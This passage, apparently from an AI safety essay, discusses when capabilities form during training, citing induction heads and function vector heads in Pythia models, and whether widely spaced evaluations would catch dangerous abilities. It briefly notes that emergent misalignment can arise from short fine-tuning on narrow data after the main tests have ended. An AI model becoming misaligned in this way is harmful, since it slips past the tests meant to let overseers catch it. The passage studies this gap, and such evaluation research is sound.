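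Whether later changes speed up or slow down relative to the run therefore matters, but induction heads can't settle this because they form near the start. Later changes could provide some evidence. In the Pythia models, function vector heads appeared well after induction heads, and few-shot accuracy kept rising gradually for the rest of training. If dangerous abilities developed as gradually, widely spaced tests would be enough. Fine-tuning is harder to cover with tests because emergent misalignment can appear after short training on narrow data, long after the main run and its tests have ended.
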